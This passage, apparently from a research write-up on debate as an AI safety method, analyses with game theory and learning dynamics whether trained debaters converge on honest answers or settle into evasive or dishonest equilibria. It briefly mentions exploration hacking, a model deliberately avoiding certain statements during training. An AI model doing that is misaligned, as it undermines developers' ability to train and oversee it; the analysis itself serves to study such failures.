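To make these payments, the payer has to observe whether each player followed the target. In a debate with several turns, the target may specify how a debater would answer an attack that its opponent never makes, and the transcript won't contain that answer. A developer who controls the model can test how the debater would answer by inserting the attack and sampling a reply, but this requires extra debates.

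The payer also has to know the target. A developer who could recognise the honest answer to every question would not need a debate. Steering is therefore better suited to conduct that a judge can recognise without knowing the answer, such as quoting a source accurately or addressing the opponent's last point. The developer could also reward honest answers on training questions with known answers, but the debaters would then have to carry the habit over to questions where nobody can pay them for being right.

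## Iterated elimination of dominated strategies

Steering payments require a payer who already knows which outcome to aim for. Abreu and Matsushima's mechanism avoids this requirement because it fines players for departing from a standard set by their own reports. The fines can be very small. The mechanism relies on iterated strict dominance. Several learning rules eventually eliminate every strategy that iterated strict dominance eliminates, but a long chain of eliminations can take far more rounds than any training run has.

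### How a small fine can outweigh a large gain

Suppose a player would gain g if the planner acted on a false report, and the planner can't charge a fine larger than f. If f is smaller than g, a simple fine for lying doesn't deter the lie. Abreu and Matsushima's planner therefore asks each player for K copies of the report and lets each copy determine a 1/K share of the outcome, for instance by drawing one copy at random. She fines whoever first departs from a reference report, which the players make separately. A player gains at most g/K by changing one copy, so the fine outweighs the gain only if K is greater than g/f. With a gain of 1 and a fine of 0.01, the planner needs more than 100 copies.

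A player who lies in every copy pays the fine only once, so the fine has to work by making each player want to start lying later than the others. *Implementation by Iterative Dominance and Backward Induction* (Katok, Sefton and Yavas, 2002) uses a coordination game in which two players each choose *a* or *b*. Each gets 200 if both choose *b*, 100 if both choose *a*, and nothing if they differ. The planner wants them to choose *a*, although both would prefer *b*. She splits the game into ten copies, each with a tenth of the original payoffs, and charges 50 to the player who chooses *b* first. If both first choose *b* in the same copy, both pay.

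A player who plans to start with *b* always does better by changing the first choice to *a*, so starting with *b* is strictly dominated. If the opponent also starts with *b*, the change loses 20 points but avoids the fine of 50. If the opponent starts with *a*, the change gains at least 10 points. If both players know that nobody will start with *b*, the same argument rules out *b* in the second piece, then in the third, and so on. After ten rounds of elimination, only a sequence of ten *a*'s remains.

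Elimination takes one round per piece, so a fine of 0.01 against a gain of 1 requires more than 100 rounds. Adding pieces can also weaken the incentive in each round. A player who corrects only the first choice may gain as little as 10 points with ten pieces, and as little as 1 point with 100.

### Why learners abandon strictly dominated moves

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1991 that under any adaptive learning process, players eventually choose only strategies that survive iterated strict dominance. They called a process adaptive if players eventually stop choosing strategies that do worse than some alternative against everything the others have recently done. Best-reply learning and fictitious play are both adaptive.

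Mertikopoulos and Sandholm prove a similar result for regularised learning in continuous time, a family that includes replicator dynamics. Suppose move α earns at least δ less than move β whatever the other players do. The learner keeps a running total of what each move would have earned, so α's total falls further behind β's by at least δ per unit of time. Under replicator dynamics, the ratio of α's probability to β's is at most its starting value times e^(−δt), which goes to zero. Once all the dominated moves are rare, they barely affect the other players' payoffs. Any move that is dominated once those moves are removed therefore starts to fall behind steadily too, and the argument repeats until no dominated moves remain.

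The learning rule affects how quickly this happens. If α and β start with equal probability and δ is 0.1, the replicator takes about 46 units of time to reduce α to 1%. A rule with a quadratic penalty removes α completely after 10.

With these rules, iterated strict dominance passes the inclusion test for any number of players and any starting point that gives every move positive probability.

Softmax policy gradient is again an exception, because its extra factor of π(a) can work against the better of two moves. Suppose β dominates α, a debater uses β half the time and α a tenth of the time, and a third move earns more than either. If β earns 0.2 less than the debater's average and α earns 0.3 less, the gradient lowers β's logit at a rate of 0.10 and α's at only 0.03, so α becomes more likely relative to β. This reversal may be temporary, but because of it Mertikopoulos and Sandholm's proof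 does not carry over.

### Supermodular mechanisms

A designer can choose rules that make the eliminations quick. A game is *supermodular* if each player gains more from raising her action when the others raise theirs. Milgrom and Roberts showed in 1990 that the strategies surviving iterated strict dominance in such a game lie between a lowest and a highest Nash equilibrium. Adaptive learners therefore end up between these two equilibria, or at the equilibrium if there is only one.

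Laurent Mathevet showed in 2010 how to add payments that make a mechanism supermodular. The idea can be shown with two players who report numbers x and y. Their true numbers are independent and average zero. If θ is player 1's true number, her payoff is −(x − θ)² − 3xy, and player 2's has the same form. When player 2 is honest, y averages zero, so honesty is player 1's best reply. But if player 2's reports are too high by 1 on average, player 1's best reply is to report 1.5 too low. Player 2 then reports 2.25 too high, and the errors keep growing.

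Now suppose the planner pays each player an extra 4xy. When both are honest, this payment averages zero and doesn't change the best reply. But it turns the last term of each payoff into +xy, so an average error of 1 by one player leads the other to err by 0.5. Each round of elimination halves the range of possible errors, so ten rounds reduce it to about a thousandth of its original size.

Mechanisms of this kind suit players who learn by best replies, which is how Healy models behaviour in his experimental comparison of mechanisms for funding public goods. But a supermodular game can have bad equilibria. The debate with a settlement s for agreeing is supermodular whenever s exceeds ½, because one debater's honesty then makes honesty more profitable for the other. If s also exceeds the judge's accuracy, agreeing on the false answer is a second strict equilibrium. Supermodularity then guarantees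 only that learners end up between the two equilibria.

### Why low regret is not enough

The elimination results depend on how the learning rule treats each move. A guarantee of low external regret is weaker, because it compares the learner's payoff only with what each fixed move would have earned. Yannick Viossat and Andriy Zapechelnyuk showed in 2013 that a coarse correlated equilibrium can consist entirely of strictly dominated moves. *Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2022) is motivated by this result.

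Debaters can have no external regret and still choose a strictly dominated move in every round. Suppose two debaters each choose which of two sources to cite and whether to cite it carefully or carelessly. Each earns 1 if they cite the same source and 0 otherwise, plus 0.1 for citing carefully, so careless citation is strictly dominated. Suppose both always cite carelessly, using the first source in odd rounds and the second in even rounds. Each earns 1 per round. The best fixed alternative, citing the same source carefully in every round, would earn 1.1 half the time and 0.1 otherwise, an average of 0.6, so neither debater has any external regret. Both do have swap regret, because replacing each careless citation with a careful citation of the same source would gain 0.1 per round.

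Piliouras and colleagues construct no-regret algorithms that converge to a coarse correlated equilibrium at rate 1/T while every agent plays a strictly dominated strategy in every period. They prove that this can happen even in structured games such as congestion games, where players choose routes that slow down as more players use them. The result still holds after small changes to the payoffs.

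The algorithms are chosen adversarially to produce this outcome. In the citation example, a suitable algorithm would follow the alternating pattern as long as the payoffs matched what the pattern predicts, and switch to Hedge if they ever differed. It would have low regret against any opponent, but nobody would arrive at it by gradient training. Hedge itself would soon learn to cite carefully. The theorem therefore shows that a developer can't rule out dominated strategies by measuring external regret alone, however quickly that regret falls, but it doesn't predict that gradient-trained debaters will play them.

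Plain win-lose debate doesn't have this problem, because the duality gap is at most 2ε when each debater's external regret is at most ε per round. A debater that used a move dominated by a margin δ in a share p of the rounds would alone create a gap of at least pδ, so p can be at most 2ε/δ.

Low swap regret excludes strictly dominated moves in the limit, but play may never settle down. Piliouras and colleagues describe a family of games with six players and two moves each in which replicator dynamics, a standard learning rule, are chaotic while swap regret falls at the optimal rate of 1/T. The players form three pairs, and the players in each pair must start with identical strategies, which would almost never happen with a random start. When Piliouras and colleagues added tiny differences within the pairs, play left the chaotic region and ended in one of several cycles, depending on the exact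 differences. In self-play with shared weights, the two players' strategies are identical because a single network supplies both, but a two-player debate is much simpler than this six-player game.

### How long a chain of eliminations takes

*Multi-Agent Learning for Iterative Dominance Elimination* (Wu, Xu and Yao, 2022) shows that standard learning rules can take exponentially many rounds to complete a chain of eliminations. In its "diamond in the rough" game, two players each name a number from 1 to K. A player earns the number she names unless it is too high, in which case she loses a large amount c. Player 1's number is too high if it exceeds player 2's by more than one, and player 2's is too high if it exceeds player 1's at all. All payoffs are scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

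Player 1 should never name 1, because naming 2 always earns more. Once player 1 stops naming 1, player 2 should not name it either, because 2 is now safe. This makes 3 safe for player 1, and the players keep eliminating numbers in turn for 2K − 2 rounds until both name K. This outcome is the only equilibrium, and it gives both players their highest possible payoff.

Wu and colleagues study *dual averaging*, a family of learning rules that includes Hedge and fictitious play and keeps a running score for each move. They assume that the learning rate never increases and that c is at least 3K². With probability at least one quarter, one of the players still gives essentially no weight to K in any round up to 3^(K−2), which is about 387 million rounds when K = 20. The bound holds even if the learners see the exact expected payoff of every move, so noisy feedback isn't the cause. The delay arises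 because each number has a good payoff until the next one becomes safe. By then it has a high score, and the number of rounds its successor needs to catch up is proportional to the number already played.

Low swap regret doesn't solve this problem either. With K and c both equal to 10, there are patterns of play in which nobody could gain more than a billionth by replacing one number with another, yet the players never both name 10, and they earn at most half of what they would at equilibrium. In simulations, algorithms designed to have low swap regret were still stuck on the first few numbers after 100 million rounds.

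Abreu and Matsushima's mechanism can produce the same slowdown. In the ten-piece coordination game, suppose two players using fictitious play both start with *b* in every piece. The best reply to an opponent who chooses *a* in the first s pieces is to choose *a* in the first s + 1, so the players advance one piece at a time. An extra *a* beyond stage s loses 20 points per round before they reach that stage and gains 30 per round once they reach it. They therefore stay at each stage for about two-thirds as long as all the earlier stages combined, and each stage multiplies the elapsed time by 5/3. Counting whole rounds, they need about 160 to reach ten *a*'s.

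For other fines, each piece multiplies the elapsed time by f/(f − g/K), where g is now what a player earns when both choose *b* throughout. With more pieces, each factor is smaller but there are more of them, and their product approaches e^(g/f). If the fine is half of g, this limit is only about 7. If g is 1 and the fine is 0.01, the players need more than 10⁴³ rounds, however many pieces the planner uses. Tiny fines are therefore useless in practice for learners that weigh all past payoffs equally, although the mechanism's main attraction is that tiny fines are enough in theory.

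The proportional delay also affects softmax policy gradient. Suppose a debater has two replies, and the first earns δ less than the second for a time t and then ε more. Under the replicator, the first reply needs a further time δt/ε to regain its original probability. Softmax policy gradient takes exactly as long, because the probability falls more slowly but also recovers more slowly.

### Learning rules that forget

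Wu and colleagues shorten the delay by gradually reducing the weight of old payoffs. They modify Exp3, a version of Hedge for players who see only the payoff of the move they made, so that in round t a payoff from round τ has weight (τ/t)^β. With β = 10, a payoff from halfway through training counts about a thousandth as much as the latest one. If β is close to the number of eliminations required, the modified rule completes the chain in polynomially many rounds, with high probability and in the last iterate. In their experiments, other methods that favour recent payoffs, including optimistic learning and increasing learning rates, did not complete the chain efficiently.

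The same weighting would reduce the overall factor in the fining mechanism from e^(g/f) to e^(g/(f(1+β))), if we ignore noise. With g/f = 100 and β = 99, the factor falls from more than 10⁴³ to about 2.7, though the players still need at least one round per piece.

A penalty for drifting from a fixed reference model also makes a learner forget old payoffs. In the continuous-time version of natural policy gradient, their influence fades exponentially at rate β, where β is now the strength of the penalty. But the penalty also outweighs small fines. With β = 0.1, a payoff advantage of 0.01 multiplies the odds of a reply by only e^0.1, or about 1.11. If the reference model uses that reply half the time, the trained debater uses it about 52% of the time. Each elimination relies on the previous one being nearly complete, so the chain of eliminations never starts.

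Wang and colleagues avoid the accumulated history. Their simplest algorithm starts from any combination of moves, then repeatedly replaces each player's move with the best reply to the others' current moves. A best reply to moves that survive l rounds of elimination survives at least l + 1, so after L repetitions, where L is the length of the chain, the players' current moves survive every round. Because payoffs are noisy, the algorithm samples each candidate reply many times, and it treats a move as dominated only if the margin is at least Δ. With N players and A moves each, it needs on the order of LNA/Δ² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. For two players with ten moves each, 18 eliminations and a margin of 0.1, their formula gives about five million samples for a 95% chance of success.

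Two more algorithms start from this result and find approximate coarse correlated or correlated equilibria that contain only surviving moves, again with a polynomial number of samples. Finding *all* the surviving moves is much harder. Even deciding whether one given move survives can require on the order of A^(N−1) samples, because the other players have that many combinations of moves.

Developers cannot sample every possible statement, but they could still use the basic idea of iterated elimination to train debaters. They would freeze one debater, train the other until it is close to a best reply, then swap the roles and repeat. A mechanism with 200 pieces would require hundreds of complete training runs, so the method is practical only when the chain of eliminations is short.

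### How people played the mechanism

Jacob Glazer and Robert Rosenthal objected to Abreu and Matsushima's mechanism in 1992. They used the coordination game to argue that a prediction based on many rounds of elimination is implausible, because people would see the outcome they both preferred as the obvious choice and stop reasoning by dominance. Abreu and Matsushima replied that they expected their mechanism to perform reasonably well, but neither side had any data.

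Sefton and Yavaş (1996), in *Abreu–Matsushima Mechanisms*, tested the disagreement with 90 people at Pennsylvania State University. Players earned 480 points for agreeing on *b* and 240 for agreeing on *a*, and the fine was 90. Three groups of 30 played the game, one with 4 pieces, one with 8 and one with 12. Each person played one practice round and 14 rounds for money, against a different opponent each time. Iterated dominance predicts that everyone chooses *a* throughout in the games with 8 and 12 pieces. With 4 pieces, the fine is smaller than the gain from one piece, so there are many equilibria.

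The results contradicted the theory. In the last seven rounds with 8 and 12 pieces, only one sequence in thirty consisted entirely of *a*'s. With 4 pieces, where the theory didn't require it, 29 of the 30 people chose *a* throughout in the final round. In every group, people typically chose *a* three or four times and then *b* for the rest, so more pieces lowered the share of *a*'s instead of raising it. Yet at least 95% of the sequences in each group contained an *a*, so people almost never made the mistake that one round of elimination removes.

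In a second experiment, Sefton and Yavaş used a game where the players also preferred the planner's outcome but risked more by aiming for it. The mechanism did better there, and using more pieces helped, but the theory still predicted behaviour poorly. Part of the failure in the first experiment may therefore have come from asking people to accept a worse outcome for themselves.

Katok and colleagues repeated the first experiment with the ten-piece game and a fine of 50. People played three practice rounds and 14 paid rounds, almost always against new opponents. None of the 43 pairs reached the predicted outcome in the first paid round. In the last round 30% did, and the average over all paid rounds was 15%. People started with three or four *a*'s on average and gradually added more, until most of their choices were *a*.

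The table compares these results with two fictitious players who start with *b* in every piece and play the same number of rounds.

| Experiment | Pieces | *a*'s predicted by elimination | *a*'s from fictitious play in the last round | *a*'s people chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sefton and Yavaş | 4 | no single prediction | 0 | nearly always 4 |
| Sefton and Yavaş | 8 | 8 | 3 | about 3 or 4 |
| Sefton and Yavaş | 12 | 12 | 4 | about 3 or 4 |
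| Katok and colleagues | 10 | 10 | 5 | mostly *a* by the end |

Slow learning could explain the results with 8 and 12 pieces about as well as limited reasoning does. But it doesn't explain the results with 4 pieces, where players using fictitious play would never leave *b*, and people in the ten-piece game learned faster than it predicts. People can reason a few steps ahead before they have any experience of the game, which the learning rules discussed here can't do. Gradient-trained debaters might start with some of this ability from their earlier training, but the updates respond only to rewards.

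Katok and colleagues also tested a sequential version that Glazer and Motty Perry had proposed. The players take turns and see each other's choices, and the last one to choose *b* pays the fine. Players can solve this version by working backwards from the final choice. Glazer and Rubinstein (1996), in *An Extensive Game as a Guide for Solving a Normal Game*, had argued that a sequence of moves can help players solve a game by showing them the order in which to compare strategies. But in the experiment, only 10% of the sequential games reached the predicted outcome, compared with 15% of the simultaneous ones, although 98% of second movers avoided dominated strategies.

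### Weak dominance and Sjöström's mechanism

Weak dominance is also an obstacle, even when the chain of eliminations is short. Tomas Sjöström's 1994 mechanism needs only two rounds, but the first uses weak dominance. Every player announces her own preferences and those of her two neighbours. She gets nothing if what she announces about a neighbour differs from what that neighbour announces about himself. What she says about herself affects her own payoff only when the other players' announcements all contradict one another, and in that case honesty is best, so lying about herself is weakly dominated. Once everyone is honest about themselves, lying about a neighbour is strictly dominated.

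Cabrales and Ponti analyse a simple version with three players who divide one unit of a good. Players 1 and 2 always want more. Player 3 is one of two types, which the players know but the planner doesn't. One type most prefers a third of the good, and the other a half. The planner wants to give each type the share that the other type prefers, so player 3 has a reason to hide her type. All three players simultaneously announce player 3's type. Her announcement affects her own share only if players 1 and 2 disagree, in which case she does better by telling the truth. Players 1 and 2 each need to match her announcement to get anything.

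The game has good equilibria, in which players 1 and 2 tell the truth, and bad ones, in which they both lie and player 3 tells the truth at most 3/7 of the time. If every message starts with positive probability, dynamics in which the probabilities of better-performing messages grow faster always converge to one of these equilibria, but sometimes to a bad one.

This happens because player 3 learns to be honest only while players 1 and 2 disagree, and they soon learn to agree. Suppose that honesty raises player 3's payoff by 0.2 when they disagree, that they disagree 10% of the time at first, and that this share shrinks exponentially at a rate of 0.1. Under the replicator dynamics, player 3's log-odds of honesty then rise by only 0.2 × 0.1/0.1 = 0.2 in total, however long training lasts. If player 3 starts out honest 30% of the time, that figure rises to only about 34%. This is below 3/7,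 so players 1 and 2 have no reason to stop lying.

Play that starts near the bad equilibria moves away to the truthful ones if player 3 happens to be honest slightly more than 3/7 of the time. Cabrales and Ponti therefore add a small, constant inflow of random messages to test whether it would move the players out of the bad equilibria. They assume that the random messages of players 1 and 2 are truthful half the time. If player 3's random messages are truthful more than about 2.2% of the time, the bad equilibria disappear. Below that level, one of them remains and attracts nearby play. The pull towards a reference model plays a similar role in language-model training, so a reference model that is almost never honest in player 3's position could help keep the lie stable.

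Best-reply dynamics avoid the bad equilibria from the same starting points because player 3 responds fully to any advantage, however small. Honesty has some advantage as long as players 1 and 2 sometimes disagree. A learner with noisy rewards can't respond this way. If players 1 and 2 disagree in one debate in a thousand, and honesty then adds 0.2 to player 3's reward, its average advantage is 0.0002. If each reward has a standard deviation of 0.18, a learner comparing average rewards needs about 6.5 million samples of each announcement to detect that difference at two standard errors.

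## Subgame-perfect equilibrium and challenges that are never made

A debater may also fail to learn a response because the situation that calls for it rarely arises. Subgame-perfect equilibrium requires good responses even to moves that nobody makes, but gradient training changes a debater's responses only through histories that actually occur. In debate, the prospect of being refuted deters a debater from lying, so its opponent seldom has to give the refutation and may forget how, as Irving and colleagues feared.

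### The example game under replicator dynamics

In the game of honest and evasive answers, let x be the share of honest answers and y the probability that the opponent would concede to one. The first debater then earns 2y on average from honesty and 1 from evasion. Conceding earns the opponent 1 more than attacking, but only after an honest answer, so its average advantage is x. The replicator dynamics are

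dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)x.

The opponent always moves towards conceding, but it moves more slowly as honest answers become rarer. Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and gives

dx/(1 − x) = (2y − 1)/(y(1 − y)) · dy.

Integrating both sides shows that y(1 − y)/(1 − x) stays constant along each path. If play ends in evasion, x is 0 and the constant equals the final value of y(1 − y), which can't exceed ¼. So any path with a constant above ¼ must end in honesty.

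| Starting x | Starting y | Constant | Where play ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | evasion, with y = 0.113 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.18 | evasion, with y = 0.235 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.27 | honesty, after x falls to 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.42 | honesty, after x falls to 0.40 |

The curve y = (1 − √x)/2 separates the two outcomes. The area below it is one sixth, so one sixth of uniformly drawn starting points end in evasion. In those cases the opponent stops learning before it has learned to concede, because the first debater no longer gives it honest answers to respond to.

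The payoffs affect how many starting points lead to evasion. If the first debater received 4 instead of 2 for an honest answer that the opponent conceded, honesty would be worthwhile whenever the opponent conceded more than a quarter of the time, and only about 8% of starting points would lead to evasion.

Softmax policy gradient eventually escapes evasion in this game, but the escape can take longer than any training run. The two equations become dx/dt = 2x²(1 − x)²(2y − 1) and dy/dt = 2y²(1 − y)²x. When honest answers are rare, their share now shrinks in proportion to 1/t instead of exponentially. The cumulative total of honest answers therefore grows without limit, and the opponent eventually learns to concede. From x = 0.1 and y = 0.1, the honest share falls to about one in 10,000 and needs about 37,000 units of time to return to 10%. If the opponent initially concedes 5% of the time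 instead of 10%, the return takes more than 700 million units.

These figures also assume exact payoffs. If a debater sampled a group of 16 answers to each question at the low point of the first path, about one group in 600 would contain an honest answer.

### Entropy bonuses and forced trembles

Developers often add an *entropy bonus*, which rewards a model for spreading its probability over its moves. With a bonus of strength τ, the opponent's strategy stops changing when its log-odds of conceding equal x/τ. This is positive, so the opponent concedes more than half the time and honesty has the higher payoff. Any bonus, however small, therefore removes the evasive equilibria from the two-move game. But debaters that have settled into evasion leave it slowly if the bonus is weak, taking several hundred units of time when τ = 0.01.

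This result depends on the number of moves of each kind. Suppose the opponent has nine equally effective ways to attack but only one way to concede. The bonus then pulls it towards conceding 10% of the time, and with τ = 0.1 there is an equilibrium in which the first debater is honest in only 0.03% of debates. A language model probably has far more ways to attack an answer than to concede to it.

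Forced *trembles*, which guarantee each move a minimum probability, work more directly. If the first debater has to answer honestly in at least 1% of debates, the opponent's log-odds of conceding rise by at least 0.01 per unit of time under the replicator. An opponent that starts at y = 0.1 therefore concedes half the time after at most 220 units. Under softmax policy gradient, this takes at most about 660 units.

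To force honest answers, though, the developer has to know which answers are honest. It could use questions with known answers and insert the true answer at the start of some debates, so that the opponent practises replying to it. Relying on the model's own random sampling is riskier, partly because a model might deliberately avoid certain statements in training, which researchers call exploration hacking.

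### Whether random variation leads to backward induction

Economists and biologists have studied the same problem in large populations whose members occasionally change strategy at random. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, simulated the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a share of a sum to a responder and both get nothing if the responder refuses. With a sum of 40 units and a minimum offer of 1, the subgame-perfect offer is 1. When every strategy started out equally common, replicator dynamics settled on an offer of 9. Hardly anyone refused an offer by then, but enough responders would have refused a lower offer to make lowering it unprofitable.

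Gale and colleagues then let a small share of each population adopt random strategies. The result depended on which side was noisier. With the proposers' noise level at 0.01, the final offer was 9 when the responders' level was 0.1, 7 when it was also 0.01, and 3 when it was 0.001. Gale and colleagues argue that responders should be noisier, because they have little at stake when offers are low and so little reason to pay attention. When noise depended on the stakes in this way and the populations started evenly mixed, the final offer was 9 for all 16 parameter combinations tested.

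They also solved a two-offer version with the same order of moves as the game of honest and evasive answers. Its bad equilibrium survives small amounts of noise only if responders are more than about 5.8 times as noisy as proposers, because a low offer is the better choice only if more than two thirds of responders accept it, and random responders accept it half the time. In the debate example, honesty becomes the better choice once the opponent concedes half the time, so unbiased noise always removes evasion. Biased noise can restore it. If the opponent's random moves concede 10% of the time and the first debater's random moves are honest half the time, evasion survives whenever the opponent is more than 1.25 times as noisy as the first debater.

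Occasional shocks can also move play out of evasion. Suppose each shock makes the first debater honest in 1% of debates and leaves the opponent unchanged. The opponent then learns a little before the first debater returns to evasion, which raises y(1 − y) by a factor of 1/0.99. Starting from y = 0.113, play leaves evasion after 92 shocks.

In *The Dynamic (In)Stability of Backwards Induction*, Cressman and Schlag find that replicator dynamics with rare shocks fully justify backward induction only in simple games, which have two players, two actions at each decision and at most three decisions in a row. An earlier version of the paper gives a longer game in which some paths that start near the backward-induction outcome move away and never return. A debate with several rounds and many possible statements is well outside this simple class.

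Hart (1999), in *Evolutionary Dynamics and Backward Induction*, reaches a more favourable conclusion with a different model. Each decision in the game has its own population, and in each period one member of each population may switch to a better action or, rarely, mutate to a random one. Hart's first example has the same payoffs as the honest-or-evasive game. When everyone evades, mutations among the opponents don't affect their payoffs, so nothing removes them. The share of opponents who would concede can therefore drift, and it eventually exceeds half. Honesty then gives the higher payoff, so honest answers spread and the remaining opponents switch to conceding.

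In longer games, a bad equilibrium can persist when play reaches neither of two successive decisions. Drift may make the first decision reachable while most of the population at the second would still respond badly, which makes a bad action the best reply at the first. This can happen in Hart's three-player example if the populations have a fixed size. Hart proves that the problem disappears as populations grow and mutations become rarer, provided that the number of mutations per generation does not shrink to zero. In a large population, a mutant waits a long time for its next chance to change, and meanwhile it keeps the later decision reachable, so the population there has time to improve. *Evolutionary Stability for Large Populations and Backward Induction* removes the condition on the number of mutations.

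A single debater has no population in which rare behaviour can survive unchanged while training continues elsewhere. Hart also assumes that mutation produces every action with comparable probability. This fits language models no better than Cabrales and Serrano's assumption that all mistakes are equally likely. His theorem is therefore better evidence for training with a large, varied pool of debaters than for ordinary self-play. More generally, Cabrales and Ponti noted in 2000 that no theory explained why learning agrees with long chains of backward reasoning in some games, such as the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, but in others does not agree with even one round of eliminating weakly dominated strategies.

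### Beliefs that play never corrects

Learners can stop at a point that is not even a Nash equilibrium if they don't see how their opponents would have responded to other moves. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, Fudenberg and Levine (1993) define a state in which each player's strategy is a best response to her beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play but may be wrong about everything else. Suppose the opponent would concede to an honest answer, but the first debater expects an attack and evades. She earns 1 by evading and could earn 2 by answering honestly, so this isn't a Nash equilibrium, yet neither debater ever sees anything that contradicts their expectations.

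A gradient-trained debater that never samples the honest answer can get stuck in the same way without holding any explicit beliefs.

Players can correct such errors by experimenting. *Steady State Learning and Nash Equilibrium* (1993) models players who meet at random, observe only the moves made in their own games, and live for a limited time. If lifetimes are long and players are very patient, their play approximates a Nash equilibrium. Patience matters because an experiment can lower a player's payoff now, while any benefit comes later. Policy gradients don't account for this tradeoff. A debater samples an unusual statement because it still has some probability, not because the result would be informative.

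Even patient experimentation doesn't guarantee subgame perfection. *Superstition and Rational Learning* (2003) illustrates this with a law in the Code of Hammurabi, under which an accused person had to jump into a river and drowning proved guilt. In a simplified game, a suspect decides whether to commit a crime, and an accuser then decides whether to name the culprit or falsely accuse someone else. The accuser is honest because he believes that the innocent never drown, so a false accusation would be exposed. This belief is wrong, but crimes are so rare that he would have few chances to use what he learned by testing it, so testing it isn't worthwhile. A belief that lightning strikes criminals would not last, because young people could test it whenever they liked.

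In the paper, false beliefs can last if they concern events at least two steps away from normal play, while patient learners soon discover errors one step away. Debate has a similar structure. A critic may criticise honestly only because earlier training taught it that false criticism fails, when the judge would often accept it. If the first debater rarely makes a mistake worth criticising, the critic seldom learns this. Honest debate can then look stable in training but break down when the critic faces a weaker debater and gets more practice.

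One remedy is to let players observe more than the moves made. The survey *Learning and Equilibrium* notes that if players see each other's complete strategies after every round, and meet a series of anonymous opponents, fairly simple learning rules can settle only at equilibria. A debater's complete strategy is far too large to display, but a developer could insert statements the debaters never made, as when checking a steering target, then sample the replies and let them affect the reward.

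### Learning a value for every move

Some algorithms learn separately at each decision instead of comparing complete strategies. In *Learning to Play Games in Extensive Form by Valuation* (Jehiel and Samet, 2000), each player records her average payoff after each of her moves. At every decision she chooses the move with the highest average, except that with a small probability δ she picks one at random. If all players learn this way and everyone sees all earlier moves, they almost surely end up playing the subgame-perfect equilibrium, apart from the random moves. The players don't need to know anything about the game, not even how many opponents they have.

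The random moves are essential. In a variant without them, where a move's value is just the payoff from the last time the player used it, play almost surely settles on a single sequence of moves, but that can be any sequence in the game, depending on the initial values. If the only payoffs are winning and losing, however, a player who has a strategy that guarantees a win eventually wins every time under this simpler rule. A debater would meet this condition if her honest case were certain to convince the judge, but a fallible judge might reject it.

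These theorems assume that players reach every decision many times. If players move at random with probability δ = 0.1 and each decision offers ten moves, a particular position three random moves away from normal play occurs about once in a million games. Jehiel and Samet point out that most positions in recorded chess games have appeared only once, and suggest grouping similar positions. A neural network groups positions automatically, which helps it respond sensibly to statements it has never seen, but their proof doesn't cover this kind of grouping.

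Counterfactual regret minimisation, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007 and later programs used to master poker, also learns at each decision. It keeps a running total of regret for every move there, and weights each round by the probability that chance and the opponent would bring play to that decision if the player were trying to reach it. A player therefore keeps learning what to do after moves she has abandoned, but hardly learns what to do after moves her opponent has abandoned.

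As with Hedge, the average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but that equilibrium may not be subgame-perfect. For a decision with two moves and payoffs between 0 and 1, the standard bound on total regret after a million rounds is about 1,414. If the opponent reaches that decision once in 10,000 rounds, choosing the wrong move every time would produce a total regret of at most 100, so the bound would hold even if the player learned nothing there.

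The algorithm does well in the honest-or-evasive game. It usually chooses moves in proportion to their positive regret, so if only one move has positive regret, the algorithm always chooses it, however small its advantage. When each debater starts with equal probabilities on its moves, the opponent always concedes from the second round onwards, and the first debater is always honest from the third. But if the first debater never gave an honest answer, the opponent would have no regret on which to base its choice.

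Gabriele Farina, Christian Kroer and Tuomas Sandholm addressed the off-path problem in 2017 by running the same kind of algorithm while requiring every move to have a minimum probability. Play then still reaches every decision, and as the minimum shrinks, the solutions approach an equilibrium that is also sensible after mistakes. Developers can't list every position in a debate, so they would have to combine this idea with sampling. The branching method of Kenton and colleagues already compares several statements from the same position, but it generates that position with the debaters' current policies, so it seldom visits positions they avoid.

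Recent work on policy gradients in games with several moves concerns how exploitable the players are rather than how they respond to errors. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) compared algorithms over thousands of training runs on four board games small enough to compute exploitability exactly. Specialised methods, including ones based on fictitious play and counterfactual regret, did not outperform ordinary policy gradients. Mingyang Liu, Gabriele Farina and Asuman Ozdaglar proved that a policy-gradient method can approach the equilibrium of a regularised two-player zero-sum game. Their guarantee applies to the best policy found during training, rather than to the average policy. These results are encouraging for win-lose debate, but they don't help with subgame perfection, because a policy can have zero exploitability and still respond badly to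 statements that a best-responding opponent would never make.

### A Moore–Repullo mechanism in operation

Mechanisms like Moore and Repullo's rely entirely on responses to moves that nobody should make. Philippe Aghion, Drew Fudenberg, Richard Holden and two co-authors analysed a simple case in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation under Information Perturbations* (2012). A seller has a good that is worth either 14 or 10 to a buyer. Both know its value, but a court does not. The mechanism is meant to make the buyer pay what the good is worth.

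1. The buyer announces a value. If she announces 14, she pays 14 and the game ends.
2. If she announces 10, the seller can accept this, in which case she pays 10 and the game ends. Otherwise, he challenges her.
3. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine of 9 and the seller offers her the good for 6.
4. If she accepts the offer, the seller receives the 6 and the fine. If she refuses, the seller pays a fine of 9 too, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

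The buyer's response to the offer reveals how much she values the good. If it is worth 14 to her, she gains 8 by accepting and 7 on average by refusing. If it is worth 10, she gains 4 by accepting and 5 on average by refusing. The seller therefore earns 15 instead of 10 by challenging a false announcement, but pays a fine if he challenges a true one. If the good is worth 14, the buyer gets 0 by telling the truth and −1 by lying and being challenged. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, she tells the truth and nobody pays a fine.

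Learners may not reach this equilibrium. Suppose the good is worth 14 to the buyer and nothing to the seller. If the buyer accepts the offer with probability a, challenging a lie earns the seller 15a − 9(1 − a) on average. This is more than the 10 the seller gets by not challenging only if a is above about 0.79. The seller's incentive to challenge therefore depends on how the buyer would respond to an offer that is never made in equilibrium.

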